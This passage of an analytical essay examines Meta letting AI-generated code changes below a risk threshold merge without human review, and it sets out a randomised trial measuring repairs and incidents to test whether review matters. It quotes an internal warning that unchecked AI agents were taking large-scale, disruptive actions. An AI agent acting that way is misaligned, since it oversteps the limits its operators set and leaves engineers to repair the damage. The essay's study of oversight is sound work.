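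**Meta will tighten the threshold only after a serious incident, unless it sets triggers beforehand.** Workers at Davis-Besse discovered the corrosion only by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The NRC took such broad action only after this near-disaster. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two within months, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

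The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* quotes a more general warning about AI agents, from an internal post in April 2026, which said that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The prediction fails if Meta lowers the threshold because of a gradual rise in reverts or rejections, without a serious incident or a preset trigger forcing it to. It also fails if an automatically approved change causes a serious incident and Meta leaves the threshold where it is.

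### A trial that would measure the effect

Mockus and colleagues note that controlled experiments are rare in software quality research because a serious outage can be prohibitively expensive. That concern hardly applies here, because Meta already merges these changes without human review. A trial could add human review to some of them, which would not expose any user to more risk than before.

Meta would start with changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles that had passed all of RADAR's checks. It would randomly assign half of them to human reviewers and let the other half merge as usual. The reviewed changes should join the ordinary queue without any sign that RADAR had approved them, or reviewers might approve them without checking carefully. Splitting changes from below the 25th percentile in the same way would also show whether human review matters more in the new band.

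Production incidents are too rare to be the main measure. Suppose unreviewed changes cause 9 incidents per 100,000 changes and human review would prevent half of them. To have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, Meta would need about 700,000 reviewed changes and as many unreviewed ones. At ten minutes a change, the reviews would take about 65 working years.

Repairs would be a more practical measure. Engineers would count any revert or later fix within, say, 60 days as a repair, and the people deciding what counts shouldn't know which changes had human review. If 2% of unreviewed changes needed repair and human review cut this to 1.5%, about 14,400 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The human review would take about 2,400 hours. Meta should still record every incident, because a repair to a log message matters much less than a repair to a payment system.

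The analysis should count every change in the group the draw assigned it to, even if a reviewer rejected the change or an engineer in the other group asked for a review. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same weakness as Vercel's.

Assigning changes one by one could also hide some of the benefit of human review. If a reviewer finds a mistake and an engineer corrects the runbook that caused it, unreviewed changes from that runbook improve too. Meta could avoid this by assigning whole runbooks to one group or the other. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues did something similar in randomised trials of reviewer recommendation at Meta, sometimes assigning all of an author's changes together. Assigning whole runbooks would require more changes and many different runbooks, because changes from the same runbook tend to succeed or fail together.

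Before the trial starts, Meta should decide how large a difference in repairs would return the threshold to the 25th percentile, and put someone outside the RADAR team in charge of the assignment list and the final count. If unreviewed changes need many more repairs, Meta could restore human review for the whole band or just for the runbooks responsible. If the difference is reliably smaller than the agreed margin and incidents don't appear to be rising, human review of this band would be hard to justify on safety grounds, though a team might still want to review changes to keep track of its own code.
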